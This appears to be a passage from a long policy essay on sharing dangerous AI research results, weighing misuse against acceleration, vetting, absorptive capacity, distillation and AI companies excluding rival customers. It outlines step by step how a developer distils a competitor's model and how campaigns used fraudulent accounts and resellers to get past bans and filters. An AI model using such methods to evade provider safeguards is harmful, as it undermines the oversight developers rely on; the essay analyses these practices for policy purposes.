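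In a similar case from biology in May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The users reached the model through a service that concealed their location. They had not passed any vetting, so the case is only an example of what a credentialed applicant might look like.

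Anthropic did not claim that the researchers were building a weapon. Such work can also lead to vaccines, and Anthropic said its cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. Andrew Weber, an outside expert who reviewed the report, went further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models.

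Asking applicants about their intentions might not help even if they answered truthfully. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An honest Biopreparat scientist would have passed an interview and then sent the results to the programme. The owner of a dangerous result therefore has to estimate p for the whole institution, including people the applicant may never have met.

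Institutional affiliation is a crude guide too. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Yet Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because filters cannot reliably detect an expert's intent. It wants to combine information about accounts and institutions with retained data that can reveal misuse. This seems better than relying on a scientist's credentials alone, though it will still turn away some people who mean no harm.

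Vetting is still useful for result A. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by the most capable attackers alone, since many other attackers have less talent and computing power. If the owner published result A, the state attacker would read it along with everyone else, and the total would be 600.1. Vetting removes 500 of that, or 83%.

The state's u might also be much lower than 200. A hacking programme that already had a similar procedure would gain little from another, and a u of 2 would add only 1 to the total. The dangerous case is a state that can exploit result A on a large scale but has not discovered it.

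### When some labs already know

Result B may also be less dangerous to share than it appears. If two of the five labs already have the method, u falls to zero for each of them. The other three contribute 3 × 0.9 × 2, so the labs' share of the hazard falls from 9 to 5.4. The total is now 6.4 under open release and 6.3 under vetted release. Both totals are more than a third lower than before, but vetted release is still nearly as dangerous as open release.

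If all five labs know the method, open release gives 1 and vetted release 0.9, so there is little reason to hide result B from anyone. But the owner will rarely be sure that they all know it, because labs treat efficient training methods as trade secrets.

Shevlane and Dafoe think an owner deciding whether to share a result should set aside the argument that another group will soon publish it anyway, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If three teams find result B and each expects another to publish it, all three may publish. The harm one release adds does depend on how soon someone else would publish, but an owner who shares a result because they expect others to publish it also helps make that prediction come true.

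### Whether the harms add up

The calculation so far adds up the harm from each reader. This is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, since two gangs that each lock a hospital's computers do about twice as much damage as one. It may be wrong for acceleration. If what matters is when someone first builds a more capable system, one lab's use of result B may be enough to bring that date forward.

Suppose, then, that the harm is 10 as soon as any lab uses the method, and that further labs add nothing. Each lab still has a 0.9 chance of using it, independently of the others. The chance that none of the five uses it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so sharing with all five gives a hazard of almost exactly 10. Sharing with just one lab gives a hazard of 9. If each lab's use instead added 2 to the harm, for the same total of 10, sharing with one lab would give a hazard of only 1.8.

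The choice matters most to an owner who wants to share result B with a few labs. If the labs' hazards are added together, cutting the list from five labs to one removes 80% of the total. If one lab's use is enough, the same cut removes about 10%, and the owner gains little by choosing that lab carefully.

It also changes the result when two labs already know the method. There is then a 99% chance that at least one of them uses it anyway, so telling the other three adds only about 0.1, compared with 5.4 by addition. The 0.1 may be too low, because labs that catch up put pressure on the leaders, who may respond by moving faster or testing less. The true figure is probably between the two, but ordinary vetting does badly under both ways of counting when no lab knows the method, because it admits all five.

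### Which trait the check selects

The state attacker and the frontier lab both pass vetting because the owner checks for a trait that is correlated with high hazard. A check works when the trait is correlated with low hazard. Vetting usually works against misuse because most would-be attackers lack a registered business and a record of honest security work, but it usually fails against acceleration because the labs that gain most have both.

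The acceleration side has exceptions too. Suppose all five vetted labs already know result B, but a sixth lab does not and would fail vetting because of the country it works in. With a p of 0.9 and a u of 2, the sixth lab would add 1.8 to the acceleration hazard. The total would be 2.8 under open release and 0.9 under vetted release, so vetting would remove about two thirds of the hazard. Vetting works here because it excludes the only lab with much to gain.

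An owner can also change the trait it selects for. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft limited MAPP access for members in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments. Microsoft could learn little from a company's reputation about what the state might do with the information. The new rule is more closely tied to that risk, though it also excludes companies that would have kept the flaws secret if the law had let them.

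### Results that carry both hazards

Many results could help both attackers and labs, such as a flaw-finding procedure that also makes a model a better programmer. If one result combined the misuse hazard of result A with the acceleration hazard of result B, open release would give 510.1 and vetted release would give 10.

Vetting has removed 98% of the total, which may lead the owner to stop worrying too soon. Nearly all of the remaining 10 is acceleration, and taking the five labs off the list as well would reduce the total to about 1.

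The 98% also depends on how the owner weighs misuse against acceleration. If the owner considers each unit of acceleration 100 times as bad as a unit of misuse, the weighted harm is 1,500.1 for open release and 990.1 for vetted release, so vetting removes only about a third of it. Testing can't settle that weighting, because it depends on how bad the owner thinks faster AI progress is.

Readers of such a result must be unlikely to attack anyone and unable or unlikely to use the result to speed up frontier AI. A frontier lab with no record of misuse meets only the first condition. An anonymous hobbyist may meet only the second, while a hospital's security team could meet both.

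The owner may not have to show every reader the same thing, because ideas, code and model weights help different people. For example, the owner of the flaw-finding procedure could run it on the hospital's software and give the security team a list of the flaws. The team could then fix them without learning how to train a better model.

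## How a frontier lab turns a rival's result into faster progress

The calculation above assumed, for illustration, that a frontier lab could do 2,000 times as much harm with result B as a research group could. There are good reasons to think the real ratio is also large. A frontier lab has a bigger data centre, and it is better at noticing which outside findings matter and at using them.

In their 1990 paper *Absorptive Capacity*, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the title phrase to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Research spending therefore produces new findings and also helps the firm use findings made elsewhere. Their evidence came from American manufacturers, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't measure the effect in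 AI.

Suppose a rival lab already has a method that cuts the computing it needs by 20%, so that 100 units do the work of 125. If result B's 30% saving is independent of that method, the computing needed falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the original, and 100 units do the work of about 179. The rival gains 54 units' worth of work from result B, compared with 43 for a lab without such a method. Savings often overlap, so the real gain may be smaller, but the rival could still end up ahead of the lab that discovered result B.

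### From announcement to training run

If the owner describes result B to a rival lab without sharing any code, the rival's staff first have to notice that it matters. AI researchers publish far more claims than anyone can read, but a frontier lab employs specialists in each part of training. A specialist who has spent months on the same problem will quickly recognise a solution.

A lab that learns of a rival's result has to decide whether to believe it. Many efficiency gains seen on a small model shrink or vanish on a large one. The lab can compare the claim with records of its own experiments, including unpublished failures. It will also take the claim more seriously if the rival tested the method at full scale.

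Next, engineers rebuild the method in the lab's own training software. A written description usually omits details its authors took for granted, but people who have trained similar models can guess many of them. Even a well-known method takes a lot of practical work to reproduce. When Meta's researchers trained OPT-175B, their 2022 counterpart to GPT-3, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months.

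The lab must also check that the saving holds as models grow. If its full training run takes 100 units of computing, it might first try the method at 1, 3 and 10 units. These tests use 14 units if the lab already has results from its old method to compare, and 28 if it has to produce those too. Result B saves 30 units on every full run, so the first full run saves more computing than the tests used. A research group with only one unit a year could run the first test but not the larger ones.

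Private data makes these tests more informative. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI scores its models on parts of its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The score, called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A lab with a good private test like this can quickly see whether a new method has helped.

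Finally, the lab uses the method in a large training run. A change to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, usually has to wait until a new run starts. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports outside estimates that the largest runs last three to four months. A rival that learns of result B just after starting such a run may therefore wait two full runs, or six to eight months, for a finished model that uses it. The lab can apply methods for later stages of training sooner.

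### Why the owner can't take result B back

Anthropic could still shut out the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview, but the owner of result B can't cut off a rival whose engineers use the method in their own data centre. The owner sees no requests there and has no account to close. Even the rival's next model may not let the owner tell whether the engineers used the method, since many different improvements can make a model better.

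Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that trying to suppress a result after releasing it may make matters worse. An owner who asks a rival to forget a result also reveals that the result is important.

Defenders can't patch result B, because it does harm by working as intended. Safety researchers and governments could try to make up the lost time by working faster, but they may not know that a rival's schedule has changed.

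A frontier lab can benefit from a rival's result even if the rival withholds the method and announces only the saving. Suppose the lab's researchers have 40 untested ideas, exactly one of which would produce that saving, and they try them in random order. They will need 20.5 tests on average, or about ten weeks at two tests a week. Without the announcement, they might have given up after the first few failures. If the rival also reveals which part of training the method changes, and only ten of the ideas fit, the average falls to 5.5 tests, or less than three weeks.

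In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's log-perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that the numbers couldn't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. Both may be right, because rivals can learn from a score how far behind they are, but not how to catch up.

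### How long copying has taken

The closest real counterpart to result B is probably Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind described in March 2022. DeepMind had found that labs were making models too large and training them on too little data. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and outperformed it, using the same amount of computing power for training. DeepMind published the method, and Meta drew on it for LLaMA, which it released in February 2023.

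| Result | What the discoverer made public | Later model from another developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A paper, then the right to query the model | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 months |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | The method and measurements | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 months |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Test scores and the right to query the model | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

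These gaps are the times between public releases, so they don't show when the second developer first used the idea. Some companies built models of GPT-3's size before Meta did. According to Wasil and colleagues, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier found that GPT-3's release probably sped up the spread of similar models by creating publicity, revealing insights about the method and encouraging open-source tools. The long gap before OPT-175B still counts against EleutherAI's claim that over 99% of the damage was done once the paper came out, because developers who knew that GPT-3 worked still had a lot to do before they had a similar model.

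The short gap between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 is more worrying for an owner who plans to publish only performance figures. o1 worked through problems step by step before answering, and OpenAI hid its raw reasoning and withheld the details of its training. Four months after o1 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, months before o1 appeared, so the short gap may reflect strong absorptive capacity, two companies working on the same idea, or both. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

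Getting the full benefit of a method can take longer than copying it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, compares the labs' progress on an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If both changes came from training models to reason, as nostalgebraist suspects, Anthropic took about a year longer to get the same speed-up, although everyone knew by then that such training worked.

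The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with programming. The effect of any single method is also hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using more computing power to answer questions, and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), at about the time models started to reason at length. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. There is reasonable evidence that rivals can copy an important result within months, but no reliable estimate of how long it typically takes.

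### What AI agents add

AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, now do part of this work inside the labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures their contribution. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

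OpenAI's research staff value the help they get from AI agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

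The success rates are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). More experiments also don't necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI's computing power has grown along with its use of agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, on an earlier set of OpenAI figures, observed that the added computing power makes it hard to tell how many of the extra experiments came from the agents.

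Outside experts disagree about the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the research group METR's tests of public models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than popular forecasts imply, because real research is messier than a benchmark.

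None of this evidence measures how quickly a lab can copy a rival's result, but there is some reason to think agents help more with copying than with original research. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the core ideas behind their recent models, and said that agents lacked judgement about which research was worth doing. A lab that copies result B already has the idea, and can test its success simply by checking whether the model reaches the same score with less computing power. Even AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents can speed up narrow tasks such as improving efficiency.

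But copying also involves work that agents do badly. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The slowest part of copying may be the training itself, which agents cannot speed up much. The timetable below illustrates the effect with invented figures.

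| Step | Weeks without agents | Weeks with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice result B | 1 | 1 |
| Judge whether it is credible | 1 | 1 |
| Rebuild the method | 6 | 2 |
| Test it at larger scales | 8 | 6 |
| Wait for the next large run | 8 | 8 |
| Train the model | 14 | 14 |
| **Total** | **38** | **32** |

Agents cut the rebuilding time by two thirds here, but the total time by only 16%. They help more if the owner has withheld the method and the rival has to search through its 40 ideas to find it. At two tests a week, the search adds about ten weeks to the timetable. If agents let the rival run eight tests a week, and it has enough computing power, the search adds less than three weeks. So as agents improve, announcing the saving but hiding the method delays rivals less.

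Agents could eventually make absorptive capacity less dependent on skilled staff, too. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that someone who stole sufficiently advanced AI software could use it to build stronger systems without assembling a talented workforce. The thief would still need a lot of computing power to benefit fully from result B.

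### Whether the labs already know

Hiding result B from frontier labs achieves nothing if they already have it. They employ many of the best researchers in the field and run far more experiments than they publish, so a lab may have already tried an outsider's idea and failed to make it work. The labs are also well ahead of what outsiders can see. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

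Recent progress at OpenAI fits this view. Cotra and Denain found that the log-perplexity of its models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. gw thinks OpenAI most likely fixed long-standing problems with large training runs and then applied two years of its own research at once. OpenAI attributes its progress mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Neither explanation depends on ideas from outside the company.

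But labs can miss a simple idea for years. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models, and the leading labs broadly did so until DeepMind's Chinchilla paper appeared more than two years later. Several labs had the staff and computers to find the mistake sooner, and DeepMind itself had trained Gopher the old way. Pachocki writes in his essay that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years.

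A lab may have known about an idea for years, but it may be one of hundreds that the lab hasn't had time to test. A rival's evidence that the idea works at full scale would move it to the top of the list, so the lab would use it sooner.

Labs also act as though their rivals could learn from them. METR's staff examined AI research at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's public report. According to a German version of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could advance other AI developers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep secrets, but a training secret has little commercial value if every competitor already knows it.

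So the objection is fairly strong for an idea that an outsider has tried only on a small model, since a lab has probably tested something like it and may not believe the claim. It is much weaker for result B, because very few organisations could have shown that the saving holds at full scale. The objection may become stronger if agents let labs test more of the ideas they have neglected. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could lead to a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, in which case any one result might not stay secret for long.

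### When the discoverer is a frontier lab

A university researcher who finds result B and tells nobody prevents the acceleration, at least until someone else finds it. If a frontier lab finds the result and keeps it from rivals, the lab's own engineers can still use the method, and they are among the people best able to do so.

How much secrecy helps then depends on whether the harms from different labs add up. In the earlier calculation for five labs, restricting the method to one lab removes 80% of the hazard if the harms add up, but only about 10% if one lab's use is enough to cause all the harm.

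The same problem arises with whole models. Mills reports a debate within Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. This would keep the models from criminals and paying customers, but the companies could still use them for AI research, one of the fields in which Mills's sources describe rapid advances. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

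Internal use is also harder for outsiders to see. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the American and British government institutes tested models only before external release and could not track models that companies used internally. Rapid internal progress could therefore surprise governments. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine this progress if a company lets them, although METR is not a government body and could not publish much of what it saw.

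Slowing a lab's use of its own discoveries would require a limit on what it builds. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. A log-perplexity limit would restrain the gains from result B better than a limit on computing power. A lab restricted to 100 units of computing power could use result B to get the performance of 143 units, but it would reach a log-perplexity limit at the same level of performance with or without result B. thezvi objects that log-perplexity covers only pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while its models improved greatly through later stages of training.

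## Excluding customers because they compete

Developers have not agreed on limits of the kind Pachocki proposes, so an owner who wants to avoid speeding up a rival lab can only withhold its work from that lab. AI companies already do this when they refuse to sell access to a customer because of what it builds or who owns it. This is the closest existing practice to screening for acceleration, though the companies give other reasons for it.

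### Rivals among Glasswing's partners

Vetting for misuse doesn't exclude competitors. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the chip maker NVIDIA, which all develop AI models, were launch partners in Project Glasswing. They maintain software that much of the world depends on, so they were obvious choices for a programme meant to repair it. Some also help to deliver the model, Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, participants can reach it directly or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

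Anthropic offered its partners the right to query Mythos Preview for defensive work. It did not give them capability results, and it described no training methods in its announcement. A Google engineer who uses the model to find a flaw in a web browser learns very little about how Anthropic trained the model.

But the engineer does keep the model's answers, and a rival with enough answers can train on them.

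### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a competitor's model typically goes through four steps:

1. It chooses an ability it wants, such as writing code, and prepares a large number of prompts that call for it.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model and stores the answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful.
3. It discards the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
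4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, until the model responds to similar prompts in much the same way.

The developer can also use the stronger model as a grader. Its own model attempts a task, the stronger model scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of both approaches in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a marking scheme.

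Distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing how its makers built it. If the owner of result B, the cheaper training method, trained a model with it, a rival could not learn the method from the model's answers, but it could still acquire some of the abilities that the savings helped pay for.

Imitating another lab's model mostly helps labs that are behind, since a leader gains little by copying a weaker model. It therefore affects the frontier less directly than result B does. It can still have an effect, because a lab that leads in mathematics may lag in programming, and leaders may hurry when followers catch up.

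The answers are cheap for a company that can afford to train large models. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A rival that sent a million prompts of 500 tokens each and got answers of 2,000 tokens each would pay $12,500 for the prompts and $250,000 for the answers, or $262,500 in total.

### Why a paying customer can be the risk

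In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number a busy programmer might reach in ordinary work.

The prompts looked ordinary too. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might do. Anthropic noticed a pattern only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A filter for requests to build weapons or break into computers would let them all through.

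These customers lied about who they were, but an honest one could do the same thing. A frontier lab could register under its own name, pay its bills, send only harmless prompts and then train on the answers in its own data centre, where the seller can't see what happens. An identity check would tell the seller who the lab was, but wouldn't stop it unless the seller also refused to serve the lab because of its business.

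A rival can benefit from a good coding model without training on its answers. Its engineers can use the model as a tool while they build their own system, just as engineers at any other software company can. This speeds up their work without producing the repetitive traffic that reveals distillation.

Programmes meant to admit trustworthy users can make fraud easier. Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three.

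Anthropic says distillation creates a risk of misuse, as well as of lost advantage, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for frontier developers, makes the same argument. It distinguishes "adversarial" distillation from authorised distillation, in which a developer makes a smaller version of its own model or lets someone else adapt one. A seller worried about acceleration would need a different distinction, because a copy with excellent safeguards could still help a lab catch up.

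### What the labs tell each other

A customer blocked by one company can go to another, so the American labs have begun to cooperate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026, says the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect distillation that breaks their terms.

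Only OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, and the rest of the account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had said in February, without mentioning the Forum, that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. Such indicators might include internet addresses or payment details that link a group of accounts.

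The Forum had set up a way to do this about a year earlier. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* adds that the arrangement protects the firms' intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. A rival can't learn how to train a model from a list of suspicious accounts, so sharing one carries little risk of accelerating AI development.

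Antitrust law limits how far the companies can cooperate. Competitors that jointly decide whom to supply may look like a cartel, even if each has a good reason to refuse the customer. A company that refuses a customer on its own runs into this problem less often. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the companies were unsure what they could share and wanted clearer guidance from the US government.

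### Refusing a customer by name

AI companies most often exclude competitors through a clause in their contracts. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids them from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. Rivals have similar clauses. When OpenAI complained that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had broken its terms, it pointed out that those terms resembled xAI's own.

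Anthropic enforced its clause against OpenAI in August 2025. Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had breached the terms by using its coding tool, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was industry standard. Anthropic was trying to let a rival measure Claude without letting it build with Claude, although the same person at OpenAI might want to do both.

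Anthropic also excludes customers by ownership. In 2025 it blocked Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude, and it refuses to sell to their subsidiaries outside China. It cites national security. Unlike the contract clause, this rule applies even to companies that have never trained a model, such as a Chinese-owned shipping firm.

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor involved both competition and Cursor's ownership. Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several developers, including OpenAI. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end its supply contract with Cursor and would not provide its forthcoming model, Astra. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November.

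OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to doubt that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation. OpenAI did not say it wanted to slow down SpaceX's AI research.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, objected that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

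OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had planned to withhold.

OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and it credited technical progress by both teams. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard.

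### When the owner changes

OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years when Cursor's ownership changed. Their contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after such a change. A seller without that clause might have had to keep supplying a rival until the contract ran out.

Even a good clause can take effect too late. Fortune (2026) quotes a SpaceX statement from June that its AI unit had been training a model jointly with Cursor "for the past few months". The Next Web (2026) reports that they released Grok 4.5 together in July. Cursor was helping to build a competitor's model before that competitor owned Cursor. A seller that wants to screen for acceleration needs to ask what a customer is working on and with whom, and keep asking after the contract begins.

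A change-of-control clause does almost nothing to protect know-how. Suppose the owner of result B had explained the method to Cursor's engineers in 2024, when Cursor was an independent start-up that mainly used other companies' models. SpaceX would have acquired engineers who knew the method along with the company. Anyone who shares a training method with a small firm should consider which labs might buy the firm or hire its staff.

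Ownership rules also need a threshold. Anthropic's rule on Chinese control applies to majority ownership, direct or indirect, so a lab with a 49% stake in a customer could have considerable influence without triggering it. A much lower threshold would exclude that customer, but also many companies with harmless minority investors.

### Resellers and side doors

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet it attributes all three distillation campaigns to Chinese companies. The companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

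Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is Anthropic's own account, and it leaves out any campaigns Anthropic missed.

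*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June, four months after the February announcement, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. The accusation suggests that the new defences had not stopped distillation. It doesn't prove that distillation was growing, because detection may have improved since February.

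It is unclear how much the copying speeds up the copiers. The Bloomberg report noted that the American labs had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation. Sixteen million exchanges took a lot of effort, which is some evidence that the answers were useful, but MiniMax would have made progress without them too.

Legitimate routes can also weaken an exclusion. If OpenAI had cut Cursor off in November, users could still have reached OpenAI's models inside the editor with their own accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would have worked for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete or background agents. Users could also have installed OpenAI's own coding extension. These options were good for programmers, but with them a rival's editor would still have displayed OpenAI's answers.

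In the earlier figures for result B, excluding all five frontier labs from the vetted readers cuts the hazard from 9.9 to 0.9. If one lab then gets the method through an affiliate, it adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, for a total of 2.7, so the exclusion still removes most of the hazard. But if one lab's use is enough to cause all the harm, the same leak adds 9, and the exclusion achieves almost nothing.

### Customers that are also suppliers

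A rule against supplying rivals is harder to apply because AI companies can be both customers and competitors. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes the largest of them as investors, suppliers and customers of one another, often all at once. NVIDIA, for example, invested $800 million in Reflection, a start-up that is training its own models on NVIDIA chips rented from SpaceX.

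Anthropic also competes with SpaceX's Grok models while selling Claude through SpaceX's programming tool and renting SpaceX's data centres. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French news report citing TechCrunch, puts the rent at a reported $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic refused to deal with any company that trains frontier models, it would lose some of the computers it needs to run its own models.

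A customer refused by one supplier can also turn to another, which limits what any one seller can achieve. Tom's Guide pointed out that Claude was still available in Cursor while OpenAI was preparing to leave. A programmer at SpaceX who loses one strong coding model can switch to another the same afternoon, so OpenAI's exclusion would have slowed SpaceX only to the extent that the replacement was worse.

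### Telling caution from commerce

A company that wants to protect its sales will often exclude the same customers as one that wants to slow AI down. The market research firm IDC, in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), treated the August decision as a commercial move that would strengthen OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. It is especially hard here to tell a safety reason from a business one (Crootof's pretext problem) because both may be true.

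The motive still matters because it affects how long the exclusion will last. A commercial exclusion slows a rival just as much while it is in force, but a better offer can end it. In some situations the two motives lead to different choices, and an outsider could look for those differences.

| Situation | A company trying to slow AI progress | A company protecting its business |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier lab offers an excellent price | Refuses | Probably sells |
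| A small firm competes for customers but can't train frontier models | Can safely sell | Has a reason to refuse |
| A frontier lab sells in an unrelated market | Refuses | Probably sells |
| The company's own researchers want to use the model to build the next one | Limits their use | Encourages it |

Most of the known cases fit a commercial motive. The contracts forbid competition, so they can exclude a tiny start-up with a similar product while allowing a powerful lab in another market. OpenAI agreed to supply SpaceX after three months of negotiation, although SpaceX was still training frontier models.

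Caution may still be a motive for these exclusions. OpenAI said it worried that SpaceX would break its terms, and a contract with better protections would be a sensible response. Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership excludes paying customers that pose no competitive threat, which is hard to explain by commercial interest alone. But Anthropic says it wants to preserve America's lead in AI, and a company can pursue that aim by slowing Chinese labs while moving as fast as possible itself.

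OpenAI has not explained its change of mind, but the terms of the December agreement would help to show its motives. If they bar SpaceX from collecting OpenAI's outputs for training and let OpenAI check that it complies, they support the explanation OpenAI gave in August. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculated instead that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

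## Sharing with a short list of people outside the frontier labs

An owner who refuses to sell to a rival may still want someone else to examine result B, the cheaper training method. An outside expert might find that the claimed saving is an error or that the method makes models harder to control. Safety researchers could also use the warning to prepare for stronger models arriving sooner. The owner could show the method to a few named people who don't have the computing power to exploit it, such as academics and staff at small non-profits.

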